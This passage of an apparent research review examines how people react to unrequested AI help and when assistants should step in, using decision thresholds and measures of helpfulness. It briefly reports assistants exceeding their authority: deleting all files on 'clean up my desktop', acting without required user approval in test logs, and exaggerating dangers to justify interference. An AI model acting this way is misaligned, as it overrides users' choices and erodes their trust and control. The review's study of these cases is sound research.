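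People in every group reported little threat. Even those who got unrequested help from Taylor averaged 2.83, well below the scale's midpoint of 4, so most of them probably disagreed that the help was threatening. The experiment also has the usual problem that people who ask for help generally want it. And it measured intentions, because nobody had real help to accept or refuse.

### Does it help to ask first?

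In a second, preregistered experiment, Harari and Amir tested whether an AI is less threatening if it waits for permission before helping. They asked 571 workers to imagine using PPointAI, a fictional add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the participant asked for help. In another, PPointAI offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed. In a third, it announced that it had taken the liberty of helping and attached a draft presentation.

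Self-threat averaged 2.47 after a request for help, 2.93 after an offer and 2.84 when PPointAI had already finished a draft without being asked. Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help (*d* ≈ 0.35 and 0.29), but offering help was no less threatening than providing it. Participants were also least willing to accept help after an offer, at 4.88, compared with 5.08 for the finished draft and 5.38 after a request.

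With about 190 people in each group, the comparison was reasonably precise. The results are compatible with an offer being anywhere from 0.18 points less threatening than a finished draft to 0.36 points more threatening on a seven-point scale. If asking first reduces self-threat, it probably does so by less than a fifth of a point, as attribution theory would predict.

The result is weaker evidence against reactance theory, which predicts that being able to refuse easily should matter most. None of the five statements used to measure threat mentions freedom, so a participant could have felt overruled without it affecting her score.

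The version in which PPointAI provided help was also mild, because it created a separate draft that the participant could ignore and left her own slides alone. The offer required her to reply and upload the data. If PPointAI had overwritten her slides, people might well have preferred to be asked. Asking first also gives people a real chance to refuse, which matters even if it doesn't make them feel more competent.

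### When the AI is better at the job

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers. Unrequested AI help increased self-threat and made developers less willing to accept the help, but only if the AI was more competent than they were.

An excellent programming assistant threatened developers more than a poor one did, so they probably didn't feel threatened simply because they hadn't asked for help. They may treat the help as a judgement of their work, which they can dismiss when it comes from a worse programmer. This fits Harari, Parke and Marr's finding that subordinates' offers don't seem to threaten people at work.

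*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports a vignette experiment with 135 people. Unrequested help increased self-threat more when the task was important to how people saw themselves. The analyst might therefore be happy for an assistant to file her expenses unasked but resent it for changing the argument of her slide.

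In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to imagine writing code with an assistant called CoCreator. On seven-point scales, those who read about unrequested help reported a greater loss of confidence in their competence than those who read about requested help (4.21 compared with 3.45, *d* ≈ 0.39). They were also less satisfied with the assistant (3.14 compared with 4.23, *d* ≈ −0.60).

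People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI lost more confidence after unrequested help. In the researchers' model, such help lowered confidence by about 0.8 points for someone with average knowledge, about 1.5 points for someone one point above average, and almost nothing for someone one point below. People who know a lot about AI may take its judgement more seriously. But one statement used to measure knowledge was about being an "expert" among one's friends, so the help may also have hurt these participants' pride more.

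The two versions of this story differed in more than who initiated the help. In the requested version, the participant mentions that she is taking longer than usual and chooses to hand over the code without reviewing it. In the other, CoCreator tells her that it has noticed she is slow and that she won't be able to review what it writes. People may have disliked the criticism, or being shut out of their own project, more than the lack of a request. A fairer comparison would have left out the remark about speed and let her check the code in both versions.

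In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which TAI, a talking tabletop device, made suggestions to the team leader. The videos covered every combination of TAI being competent or not and waiting for the leader to ask or cutting in. Half the participants answered as if they were the leader, and half as if they were team members. The table shows the leaders' averages for autonomy and for self-efficacy, which is belief in one's ability to do the job.

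| TAI's behaviour | Autonomy (1–5) | Self-efficacy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Less competent, waits | 3.76 | 4.55 |
| Less competent, cuts in | 3.73 | 3.87 |
| Competent, waits | 3.71 | 5.79 |
| Competent, cuts in | 2.44 | 4.21 |

Autonomy fell sharply only when TAI was competent and also cut in. Self-efficacy was highest when TAI was competent but waited, so working with a capable machine may make people feel more capable, as long as they decide when to use it.

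People who answered as team members gave similar ratings. They rated the leader's autonomy at 3.59 when a competent TAI waited and 2.40 when it cut in. They also thought the leader was less accountable for the work when it cut in (4.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.37 when it waited). The theories of why help hurts mostly concern how recipients see themselves, but unrequested help may also change what their colleagues think of them. If an assistant corrects the analyst in front of her manager, she may have good reason to worry about her reputation even if her confidence is intact.

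The videos differed in more than TAI's competence, though. When the team discussed holiday plans, the competent TAI suggested that everyone mark them in a shared calendar, while the less competent one suggested that everyone e-mail the leader, who could "then decide". E-mailing is clumsier, but it leaves the leader in charge, which may be partly why autonomy stayed high. TAI also spoke more often in the versions where it cut in, and it spoke aloud in front of the whole team. A private suggestion in the margin of a document might be much easier to accept.

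### Trials of working assistants

In all of these experiments, people imagined being helped. Trials in which people used a real assistant are smaller and have more mixed results.

The most negative reactions came from players of a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. In *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026), ten players had an AI helper called PEARL, which commented every time they connected two parts of the board. The comments were on by default, but players could turn them off. At least five of the ten minimised or abandoned PEARL. Four complained about its interruptions, including one who said it gave feedback before he had finished his changes. Players also reported more frustration with PEARL than with a display of other players' solutions (56.5 compared with 43.2 on a standard workload questionnaire).

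Li and colleagues compare PEARL to Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to pop up in Microsoft Office. Players seldom objected to what PEARL told them, and several liked its explanations when they had sought them out. But three players found some answers generic, and one received advice about a piece he had already removed. Another disliked hints in general because he felt the game was "hand-holding" him. His complaint sounds more like a reaction to a threat to his independence than annoyance at bad timing.

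*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports much warmer reactions from a trial that Google DeepMind ran with 16 employees of a large software company. For a week, the participants wrote whatever they liked with AI "partners" that offered suggestions unprompted. Each suggestion appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if ignored. Clicking the tag revealed a question about the draft, and the writer could then ask the partner to make the suggested change.

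The partners stepped in 1,100 times, and writers ignored 58 per cent of these interventions. Writers read the suggestion without asking for a change in 20 per cent of cases and had the partner write or revise text in the other 22 per cent. They kept 84 per cent of the text the partners produced. Satisfaction averaged 8.2 out of 10 and rose by about a third of a point with each session.

People can ignore most of an assistant's suggestions and still be glad to have it. One participant complained that a partner had stayed silent when stepping in would have helped. Another said she sometimes didn't know what to ask an ordinary chatbot. This problem is the main argument of people who think we get too little unrequested help.

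But these writers had given a kind of permission for the unrequested suggestions, because they had created many of the partners themselves, decided what each was for and described when it should step in. When writers had selected a passage, which comes closer to asking for help, they ignored only 35 per cent of the suggestions, compared with 64 per cent after a pause in typing. The trial had no version that helped only when asked, so it can't show whether people would have been happier with one.

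Yoshida, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *AToM CoWriter*, compared unrequested AI help with requested help. Eleven engineers each wrote one short story with an assistant that prepared suggestions after 20 seconds without typing, and another with a chatbot that only answered requests. They felt better able to express themselves with the unrequested suggestions, and their workload was about the same. Their sense that the story was their own did not drop significantly.

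With only eleven people, however, the study probably could not have detected anything smaller than a large drop in ownership (a *d* of roughly 0.9). The assistant also had a button for requesting suggestions without typing a prompt, so some of the help in that condition was requested. Not everyone liked the help. One engineer found the assistant "meddlesome" when it acted on its own, though he was glad it was working in the background, and called this "a very selfish feeling". Another appreciated help with phrasing but felt that suggestions about the story's theme invaded his territory. That fits the finding about identity-relevant tasks, since a theme is more personal than a choice of words.

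Yoshida and colleagues hypothesize that unrequested suggestions can protect people's sense of ownership because such suggestions are easy to reject. Someone who has spent two minutes writing a prompt may feel that she ought to use the answer, while she can discard a suggestion that took her no effort to get. This fits Greenberg and Saxe's finding that students were kinder about a useless book if they had asked for it.

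In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) studied how much initiative people want an assistant to take. Sixteen people explored public data on fatal police use of force in the United States with the help of an assistant called SpotMe. It follows the user's screen, speech and clicks, and decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help or help directly. After trying it, participants could look up why it had acted or stayed silent, and then choose what it could observe and how far it could step in.

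Some participants let SpotMe keep observing everything but allowed it only to ask, or kept it silent. This suggests that they objected to the interruptions more than to being watched, though they were using a researcher's computer and not their own files. Some also changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that SpotMe could follow them better, a small burden of unrequested help that the vignettes leave out.

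In an earlier study by Khan and colleagues, 14 people thought an AI was helping them, but a researcher was secretly writing the messages. They responded positively to 38 of 70 unrequested interventions, or 54 per cent, even though the researcher was careful, could see their screens and could hear them thinking aloud. The poor reception of some AI assistants may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to give unrequested help well.

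Khan and colleagues also describe two proactive programming assistants. Codellaborator shows users what the AI is doing and steps in less often if they ignore it, while ProAIDE briefly explains its suggestions and previews the changes. Users found these features helpful. Programmers seem the most likely to feel threatened by help with code, so it would also be useful to know how these assistants affect their sense of competence.

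*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reactions depend on circumstances. In the study, 32 people answered factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while sensors tracked their mouse movements and sweating. Software used these signals to predict when each person was struggling, and an AI then offered an explanation. Everyone also tried two other versions, one that offered help away from the moments of difficulty and one that offered it at random times.

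Well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 62 per cent, and people accepted it most often. They also rated it as more benevolent, although the kind of help was the same. Vignettes usually describe help at one fixed moment, so they can't show this effect of timing. But trivia questions probably matter little to how people see themselves, and the same timing might do less to reassure a programmer stuck on her own code.

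### Threat or annoyance?

The vignettes suggest that unrequested AI help hurts people's feelings, while several of the trials suggest that people can be quite happy with it. Both may be true, because the trials mostly measured whether people found the assistant useful, tiring or intrusive, not whether it made them doubt themselves, and a writer could give her AI partners eight out of ten and still feel a little less sure of her own ideas.

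The participants also differed, since everyone in the Google DeepMind trial already used AI for writing at least weekly, and the engineers who wrote stories all used language models frequently. People who dislike AI are less likely to volunteer for a week with it. Most participants also had little at stake. Few engineers base their self-image on their short stories, so an assistant's help was less threatening.

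Novelty could affect the results in either direction. People may enjoy a new assistant for a few days and then tire of it, although satisfaction in the writing trial rose over the week. Participants in a vignette imagine a single encounter, and an unprompted message from ChatGPT was probably new to many of them. Someone who gets such a message every morning might stop taking it as a comment on her ability.

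A fading tag is also much easier to dismiss than PEARL's comments on every move. People reading a vignette can't ignore the help and carry on, so the message remains the most important thing in the story. In real work, someone who ignores a suggestion may have forgotten it a minute later.

The biggest uncertainty is whether self-threat is even the main reason people dislike unrequested AI help. The mediation results allow a rough check. In Harari and Amir's first experiment, each extra point of self-threat went with 0.42 points less willingness to accept help. With ChatGPT, the missing request raised threat by 0.33 points, so if the link was equally strong for both helpers, threat accounts for

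0.33 × 0.42 ≈ 0.14 points

of the 0.52-point fall in willingness, or about a quarter. The same calculation gives just over half for Taylor and about two fifths for PPointAI's offer. In the CoCreator experiment, unrequested help lowered people's intention to use the assistant by 1.64 points, and 1.41 points of this remained after Diebel and colleagues accounted for lost confidence.

These shares are rough estimates. They could be too high, since mediation analysis can't establish that threat causes the unwillingness, or too low if the questionnaires measured threat imprecisely. But they suggest that something other than threat explains much of the reaction to AI. Annoyance at the interruption is an obvious candidate, and it would also explain the lower ratings of Microsoft Teams. Other possibilities are distrust of the AI and not wanting help.

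If unrequested help mainly threatens people, they should mind it more when the AI is more competent, as the developers did. If it mainly annoys them, they should mind it less, because a better assistant wastes less of their time. People should feel most threatened when the help is with work they are proud of, and most annoyed when they are concentrating, whatever the task. A company that improved its assistant might therefore get fewer complaints about interruptions while making more of its users doubt themselves.

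Researchers could test whether people react to the AI itself or to how it behaves by extending the trick Khan and colleagues used. A hidden person would write all the help, and the researchers would tell participants that it came from either a colleague or an AI. Half of each group would ask for help, and the other half would get it unasked. Since the wording, timing and quality would be the same on average, any difference in reactions to the two helpers would come from what participants believed about them. Participants would rate self-threat and annoyance separately, and the researchers would record whether participants used the help.

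Such an experiment might give different results as AI improves. The developers felt threatened by an AI that was better than they were, but if an assistant makes better slides than everyone in the firm, that reveals little about the analyst in particular. Few people feel stupid because a calculator is faster than they are. Attribution theory would then predict less threat to her sense of ability, though she might worry about her job instead, which Harari and Amir's questions about self-threat don't cover.

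## When should an assistant step in unasked?

Suppose that at 10 p.m. an AI assistant finds a wrong sales figure on slide six of a talk an analyst will give at 9 the next morning. Whether it should tell her depends on how much the correction would help her, how much the interruption would burden her, and how likely she is to ask about the figure anyway. People who disagree about unrequested help often disagree about these three quantities. Combining them in one formula shows which disagreements would change the decision.

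### Benefit against interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied such a formula to LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an e-mail, LookOut used the words in it to estimate the probability that she would want to check her calendar or arrange a meeting. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then had to either open the calendar or leave her alone.

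There are four possible outcomes, because she may or may not want the calendar and LookOut may or may not open it. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and weighted it by its probability. Opening the calendar is the better choice if the probability that she wants it is above a threshold:

*p*\* = cost of acting when she doesn't want it ÷ (that cost + gain from acting when she does)

If opening an unwanted calendar loses the user 1 point and opening a wanted one gains her 5, LookOut should open the calendar whenever the probability that she wants it is above 1/6, so it should sometimes do so even when she probably doesn't want it. This threshold rises when she is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted window then disrupts her more, and falls when she is in a hurry, because having to open the calendar herself would then set her back more.

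An's survey of research on always-on assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, uses the same rule: an assistant should step in only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm of interrupting. According to An, researchers studied the harm of interruptions rigorously between 1999 and 2017, when software could do little to help. An adds that those who have built far more capable assistants since 2024 rarely cite that research and account for the harm only in part, such as by penalizing false alarms.

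### The cost of being helped unasked

Horvitz's examples of costs mostly concern attention and time. The psychological research suggests also counting threats to a person's self-image and lost autonomy as costs, and considering that people sometimes ask for help on their own.

Let *p* be the chance that the analyst needs and wants the help, *B* its benefit if she does, and *C* the cost of interrupting her if she doesn't. Let *T* be the psychological cost of getting help without having asked, which she pays whether or not she wants the help. Finally, let *q* be the chance that, if she needs and wants the help, she would ask for it anyway. The expected values are then:

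stepping in = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *T*

waiting = *pqB*

Stepping in is better when the first is greater than the second. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

*p* > (*C* + *T*) ÷ (*B*(1 − *q*) + *C*)

The table shows the threshold when *B* is 5 and *C* is 1.

| Assumption | *T* | *q* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the interruption has a cost | 0 | 0 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |
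| Unrequested help also has a psychological cost | 1 | 0 | 1/3, or about 0.33 |
| She also has an even chance of asking | 1 | 0.5 | 4/7, or about 0.57 |

If *T* is greater than *B*(1 − *q*), the threshold is above 1 and the assistant should always wait. In this example, that happens when the chance that the analyst would ask for help she wants is above 80 per cent. Someone who thinks helpers should wait may believe that *T* is large or that *q* is close to 1. Someone who thinks people get too little help probably believes that *q* is close to 0, as it is for the sales figure. Someone who thinks the manner matters most would object to giving *T* a single value, since it may be much smaller for a short note than for a rewritten slide.

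The formula leaves out the embarrassment she may feel about asking an expert for help and any delay before she asks. Both omissions make waiting look better than it is. The formula also treats each decision separately. If each unwanted offer makes her more likely to refuse the next, *C* should include the value of the good offers she will later turn down.

### When she needs the practice

Help can also cost people practice. Let *L* be the value of the practice that the analyst loses when she uses the help. She loses it whether or not she asked, so *B* becomes *B* − *L* in both of the expected values:

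*p* > (*C* + *T*) ÷ ((*B* − *L*)(1 − *q*) + *C*)

If she only wants a chore done, *L* is 0 and the threshold stays at 0.57. If she is learning to make charts and the lost practice is worth 2 points, the threshold for making the chart rises to 0.80. At 3 points, the threshold reaches 1, so the assistant should never make the chart unasked, even if certain that she would be pleased.

Suppose the assistant could instead give her a hint. This would be worth 4 points rather than 5, because she would have to do the work, but she would lose no practice. *T* can stay at 1, since hints made the Dutch children feel less able by about as much as answers did. The threshold for the hint is then 0.67, which is below the threshold for giving the learner a finished chart (0.80) but above the one for giving a chart to someone who wants the chore done (0.57). The assistant could therefore be right to give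 one analyst a hint and another a finished chart, even if both were equally likely to welcome help.

### Which amounts can be estimated?

The easiest amount to estimate is *p*, although software is better at detecting when people need help than when they want it. The estimate also depends on what the user has told the assistant. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) describes tests of whether AI systems watching videos could pick the right moments to help. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed moments and unnecessary interventions, training improved a system's timing by about 12 points when it had a specific objective, but by less than 5 when it had only a general role. This suggests that an analyst would get better-timed help by asking her assistant to flag any figure that differs from the sales database than by asking it to help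 with presentations.

A developer could estimate *q* by having the assistant stay silent in some situations and counting how often people ask for help. *q* would be low among students using the logic tutor Deep Thought, who typically requested no hints. For chores, minutes saved and minutes lost are reasonable measures of *B* and *C*, but the value of a better argument on a slide is much harder to measure.

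*T* and *L* are mostly guesses. Harari and Amir measured how much unrequested help raises self-threat, but nobody knows how many minutes of saved work would make up for the added threat. Experiments on skill measure the loss in test scores, which is also hard to weigh against a finished report.

Nobody has measured *T*, but we can check whether a guess at its value would change the decision. With *q* at 0.5 and no lost practice, the threshold is 0.43 if *T* is 0.5 and 0.86 if *T* is 2. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure the analyst wants help should step in at either value, while one that is 60 per cent sure should step in only at the lower value.

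Health apps on phones can send prompts at random moments and learn which ones improve a short-term outcome that researchers have already validated. This is harder for a general assistant, which has no such agreed outcome.

### From silence to a finished job

LookOut could do nothing, ask the user a question or go ahead. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds others, including monitoring and escalating. For the analyst's slide, the main possibilities are silence, a quiet option, a hint, an offer, a reversible action and a finished action.

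*Silence* takes none of the analyst's attention and leaves her all the practice. It is the best choice if she will probably notice the problem or ask about it. But silence also has consequences. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a system for assisting shoppers that has five possible interventions, including holding back, and forecasts the consequences of each. For slide six, a similar forecast for silence would be that a client sees the wrong figure.

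A poor assistant can also seem considerate because it rarely speaks. In the video tests, a system called Dispider made few unnecessary interventions in one condition, but scored only about 1 out of 100 because it missed nearly all the moments when it should have helped. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) likewise warns designers of AI code-review tools against both commenting too much and leaving useful support unused.

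*A quiet option* is visible but doesn't require an answer. In LookOut's manual mode, users could choose to have a small icon show a red check mark whenever the program would otherwise have acted. Moving the cursor over the icon showed them what LookOut would have done. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which an AI listens to teachers discussing lesson plans and prepares materials without joining in.

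A quiet option works mainly by raising *q*, because people who see that help exists can ask for it. They keep control and can easily ignore the option if they don't want help. But it doesn't help people who never look at the icon, so it would be a poor way to tell the analyst about an error twenty minutes before her talk.

For the sales figure, a hint has nearly all the benefit of a correction, and it lets her check whether the assistant is right. A hint is less useful if she already knows what to do and has no time to do it.

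In Harari and Amir's second experiment, an offer of help was no less threatening than a finished draft, so the main advantage of an offer is that the user can refuse before anything changes. Horvitz showed that offers are best when *p* is in a middle range. Suppose the user loses half a point by reading and answering an offer, and that *B* is 5, *C* is 1, *T* is 1 and *q* is 0. The assistant should then stay silent if *p* is below 0.3, make an offer if *p* is between 0.3 and 0.5, and act if *p* is higher. If a mistaken action couldn't be undone and *C* were 9 instead of 1, the assistant should keep making offers until *p* reached about 0.94.

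*A reversible action* saves her from having to answer. The assistant might put a corrected copy of slide six next to the original, so she can use it or delete it. This works only if she notices the change and can easily undo it. Horvitz also recommended doing less when the program was unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose.

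*A finished action* saves the most work, so it suits chores that the analyst has already agreed to hand over. It can also be justified without agreement if harm is imminent. If she is about to e-mail one client a deck containing another client's confidential prices, she has no time to ask for help, so *q* is 0. If preventing the mistake is worth 100 points, and *C* and *T* are both still 1, the threshold is 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

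The assistant should still do only what is needed to prevent the harm. Holding the e-mail for a minute and telling her why would be enough, and she could then send it anyway. Deleting the attachment would go further than necessary. An assistant that exaggerates dangers could use the same calculation to justify almost any interference, which is a reason for developers to define emergencies narrowly.

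### Choosing the moment

The best form of help can change within minutes. While the analyst is still typing the figure, she may well correct it herself. Once she has closed the file, she is less likely to, and after the talk it is too late. *FLUID* (2026), which concerns AI guidance for practical tasks, gives each intervention a time window. The window opens when the user has finished speaking or first shows signs of needing help, and closes when the help would no longer be useful.

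AI models tend to speak too early. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) describes this tendency in group chats, where models had to choose when to contribute. Speaking early is a particular disadvantage under the decision rule, because the people involved may be about to solve the problem or ask for help.

LookOut waited before stepping in. Horvitz recorded how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, though the time levelled off for very long ones. LookOut therefore used the length of each message to set the wait. Users could also have it learn their own reading habits or wait for a fixed time.

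### Letting people set the level of initiative

LookOut's users could set the thresholds for asking and acting directly, or give values to the outcomes and have the program calculate them. But few people know whether they want help at a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Most would find it easier to write a rule such as "Always ask before purchases over $50", an example from *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

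Their other examples show that a single setting ranging from "quiet" to "helpful" would miss many user preferences. One user wants to hear about deliveries only after six on weekdays, another cares more about saving energy than about convenience, and a third wants brief replies without explanations. Someone could also want frequent reminders but insist on approving every action.

A new assistant has none of this information, and early mistakes can lead people to switch it off. Xuan and colleagues therefore trained their assistant on simulated week-long routines of 1,000 AI-generated people, then had it adapt to real users' feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised replies, and their satisfaction and trust increased over several sessions. But the study used scenarios, so it doesn't show whether people would keep the assistant on in daily life.

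How much initiative an assistant should take also depends on the task. *T* is higher for work the analyst identifies with, and *q* is lower on an unfamiliar task. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested smart glasses that display unrequested guidance during tasks with many steps, such as making tea. Of 20 participants, 90 per cent found the guidance useful, and those new to the tasks agreed most strongly. The same guidance should become less valuable as people learn the steps, so an assistant that never adjusts would eventually give experts instructions they don't need.

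Separate settings for each task can be a nuisance if there is no master switch. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how Apple's Workout Buddy began coaching him in a cheerful voice through his headphones at the gym. He had apparently agreed to it while updating his phone. After several workouts he found the setting, but he had to turn the coach off separately for every type of exercise. He silenced it for weightlifting, and it still coached him on the elliptical trainer the next day.

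People's settings also show what they like more reliably than what is good for them. A student may choose the highest level of help because it makes her homework easy. An assistant could ask her which skills she wants to keep or develop, and use her answer to decide whether to give her hints or finished work.

### What a dismissal means

If the analyst closes a suggestion about her chart, she may be busy, have already fixed the chart, think this suggestion was poor, or dislike help with charts. People can like an assistant and still dismiss most of its suggestions, as the writers in the Google DeepMind trial did.

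A short calculation shows how much an assistant should learn from a dismissal. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the analyst generally wants help with charts. People who want such help still dismiss half of the suggestions, while people who don't want it dismiss 95 per cent. After one dismissal, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that she wants help as

(0.70 × 0.50) ÷ (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55

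If she dismisses three suggestions in a row, the chance that she wants help falls to about 25 per cent, assuming that each dismissal is independent of the others. The assistant should therefore become more cautious after the first dismissal and probably stop after the third. If its developers had wrongly assumed that people who want help dismiss only a tenth of suggestions, a single dismissal would have reduced the chance from 70 to 20 per cent. She might then have lost help she liked after dismissing one suggestion only because she was on the phone.

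Once the assistant stops making suggestions, it stops getting evidence about whether the user wants them. It could instead switch to a quiet option, which would let the user show renewed interest without refusing anything. LookOut learned partly in this way. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program recorded the message as one that called for scheduling, whether or not it had offered to help.

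Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler, so it also withdrew politely. If the user didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help or detected her saying "hmmm".

The simplest way to interpret a dismissal is to let the user explain it. With one click, the analyst could choose "not now", "not on this slide" or "never for charts". Microsoft's design guidelines for AI recommend telling people how their actions will affect what the system does later. If closing a suggestion will turn off all help with charts, she should know that before she closes it.

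### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for models that take actions to its document, the Model Spec, and summarised them in its *Model Release Notes*. A model should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible actions, disclose irreversible ones and cause little disruption. As an example of a misunderstood task, OpenAI (2025) imagined an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

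The word "implicitly" is open to interpretation. An analyst who told her assistant to keep a slide deck current has arguably agreed to a corrected sales figure, but it is much less clear that she has agreed to a new argument.

OpenAI published the current version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It also added guidance on how models should use memories and past conversations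 to work out what people want, which would improve the estimate of *p* in the decision rule.

These values can conflict. If the analyst leaves a chart half finished, completing it might be faithful to her intent, but a hint might better support her ability to act for herself. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach, so any wishes she has expressed should presumably decide the matter. Otherwise, the model has to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI admits that its present models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the spec.

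In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages models from encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. That section is about companionship, so the value of human agency is more relevant to the problem of lost skills. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit them. This matters for a proactive assistant, which can increase its own use by interrupting more often. Selland suspects that companies add uninvited features because they need more engagement to justify their spending on AI.

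Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules for its model, Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to share relevant information by default, keep to what people have asked and authorised it to do, and point out apparent mistakes while respecting people's decisions. This suggests that Claude should tell the analyst about the sales figure and leave the slide alone unless she has given it permission to make changes.

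Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid needless delays on long tasks by finding a way to ask people questions or by making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It considers pausing for confirmation most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This matches the higher threshold for actions that can't be undone, though Anthropic gives no numbers.

Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Writing code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming does her no harm, but someone who wants to learn may need a different kind of help. In the decision rule, this means people decide how much *L* matters to them. But a proactive assistant often has to act before anyone has told it what they want, and an analyst who has never thought about whether she wants to stay good at making charts won't have recorded that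 preference in her settings.

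## How should an assistant's helpfulness be measured?

Suppose the analyst's firm lets her try two proactive assistants for a month each and wants to keep the one that helps her more. The firm could count the suggestions she accepted, ask how satisfied she was, or test how well she makes charts alone afterwards. People who think helpers should wait would want to know what she refused and whether she switched either assistant off. People who think we get too little help would look for errors she would have missed without it. People who think the manner of helping matters most would check what she was able to do after being helped. These groups could choose different assistants after watching the same two months.

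### Six measures and how they mislead

The easiest measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions that people accept. An assistant can raise it by suggesting only what is obviously welcome, because the rate doesn't count the times it should have made a suggestion and didn't. The rate also rises when people don't realise they can refuse, as may have happened with the unfinished steps in Deep Thought.

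*Satisfaction* covers more, but people rate help before they know how it turns out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could leave people holding false beliefs, making value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users choose which conversations to rate, and they had asked for most of this help, so the study provides little evidence about unrequested help. But it shows that people can approve of help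 they may later regret.

*Continued use* can be a misleading measure of helpfulness, though it seems harder to fake because people stop using things that annoy them. An analyst who can no longer make a chart without her assistant has a strong reason to keep using it, so the harm it did her would raise its score. A good tutor would score lower once a student had learned the subject and no longer needed it.

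*Task success* is how well the work turns out with the assistant's help. It is a weak measure of helpfulness unless we know how the work would have turned out without that help, and it depends on who defines success. For example, the rewritten slide was better by most standards, but it no longer made the analyst's point.

*Later unaided performance* shows whether help has weakened people's skills, as it did in several experiments with AI. It is a poor measure for chores that people are glad to be rid of. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone with GPS any less empowered because she can no longer navigate by the stars. An assistant that did nothing might also score well on this measure, even if it let the analyst present a wrong sales figure to her client.

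The last candidate is *endorsement on reflection*, which means asking people later, when they know the help's benefits and drawbacks, whether they would want it again. This comes closest to what most of us mean by having been helped. But people can only judge the effects they know about, and the analyst who never got a warning doesn't know it was missing. She may also have grown used to the assistant and lowered her standards to match its work. Reflection is therefore most useful for deciding how much weight to give the other measures, after we have used them to gather the facts.

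### Two assistants in opposite order

Say that the first assistant makes 20 suggestions in a month and the analyst accepts 18, while the second makes 100 and she accepts 50. The first wins easily on acceptance rate, by 90 per cent to 50. Now suppose that each accepted suggestion saves her six minutes and each rejected one costs her one minute:

first assistant = 18 × 6 − 2 × 1 = 106 minutes saved

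second assistant = 50 × 6 − 50 × 1 = 250 minutes saved

The second assistant saves her more than twice as much time. But if each rejected suggestion breaks her concentration and loses her five minutes, the first saves 98 minutes and the second only 50, so the ranking reverses again. The firm can't tell from a log of clicks which assistant is better, because the log doesn't show how much time she loses to an interruption.

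*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 30 students and professionals who judged described situations. They accepted only 26.7 per cent of help that was correct but competed with what they were doing, but 97.8 per cent of help that an assistant prepared overnight, even though it needed correcting in the morning. Scoring help by its correctness would rank the kind they mostly rejected above the kind they almost always accepted.

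The participants also read week-long logs in which an assistant sometimes acted without getting the approval its user required. Although the results of its actions were always correct, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In logs where the assistant behaved well, overstepped and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). Ratings of the last action alone would not have shown this loss of trust.

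### How benchmarks decide when help is due

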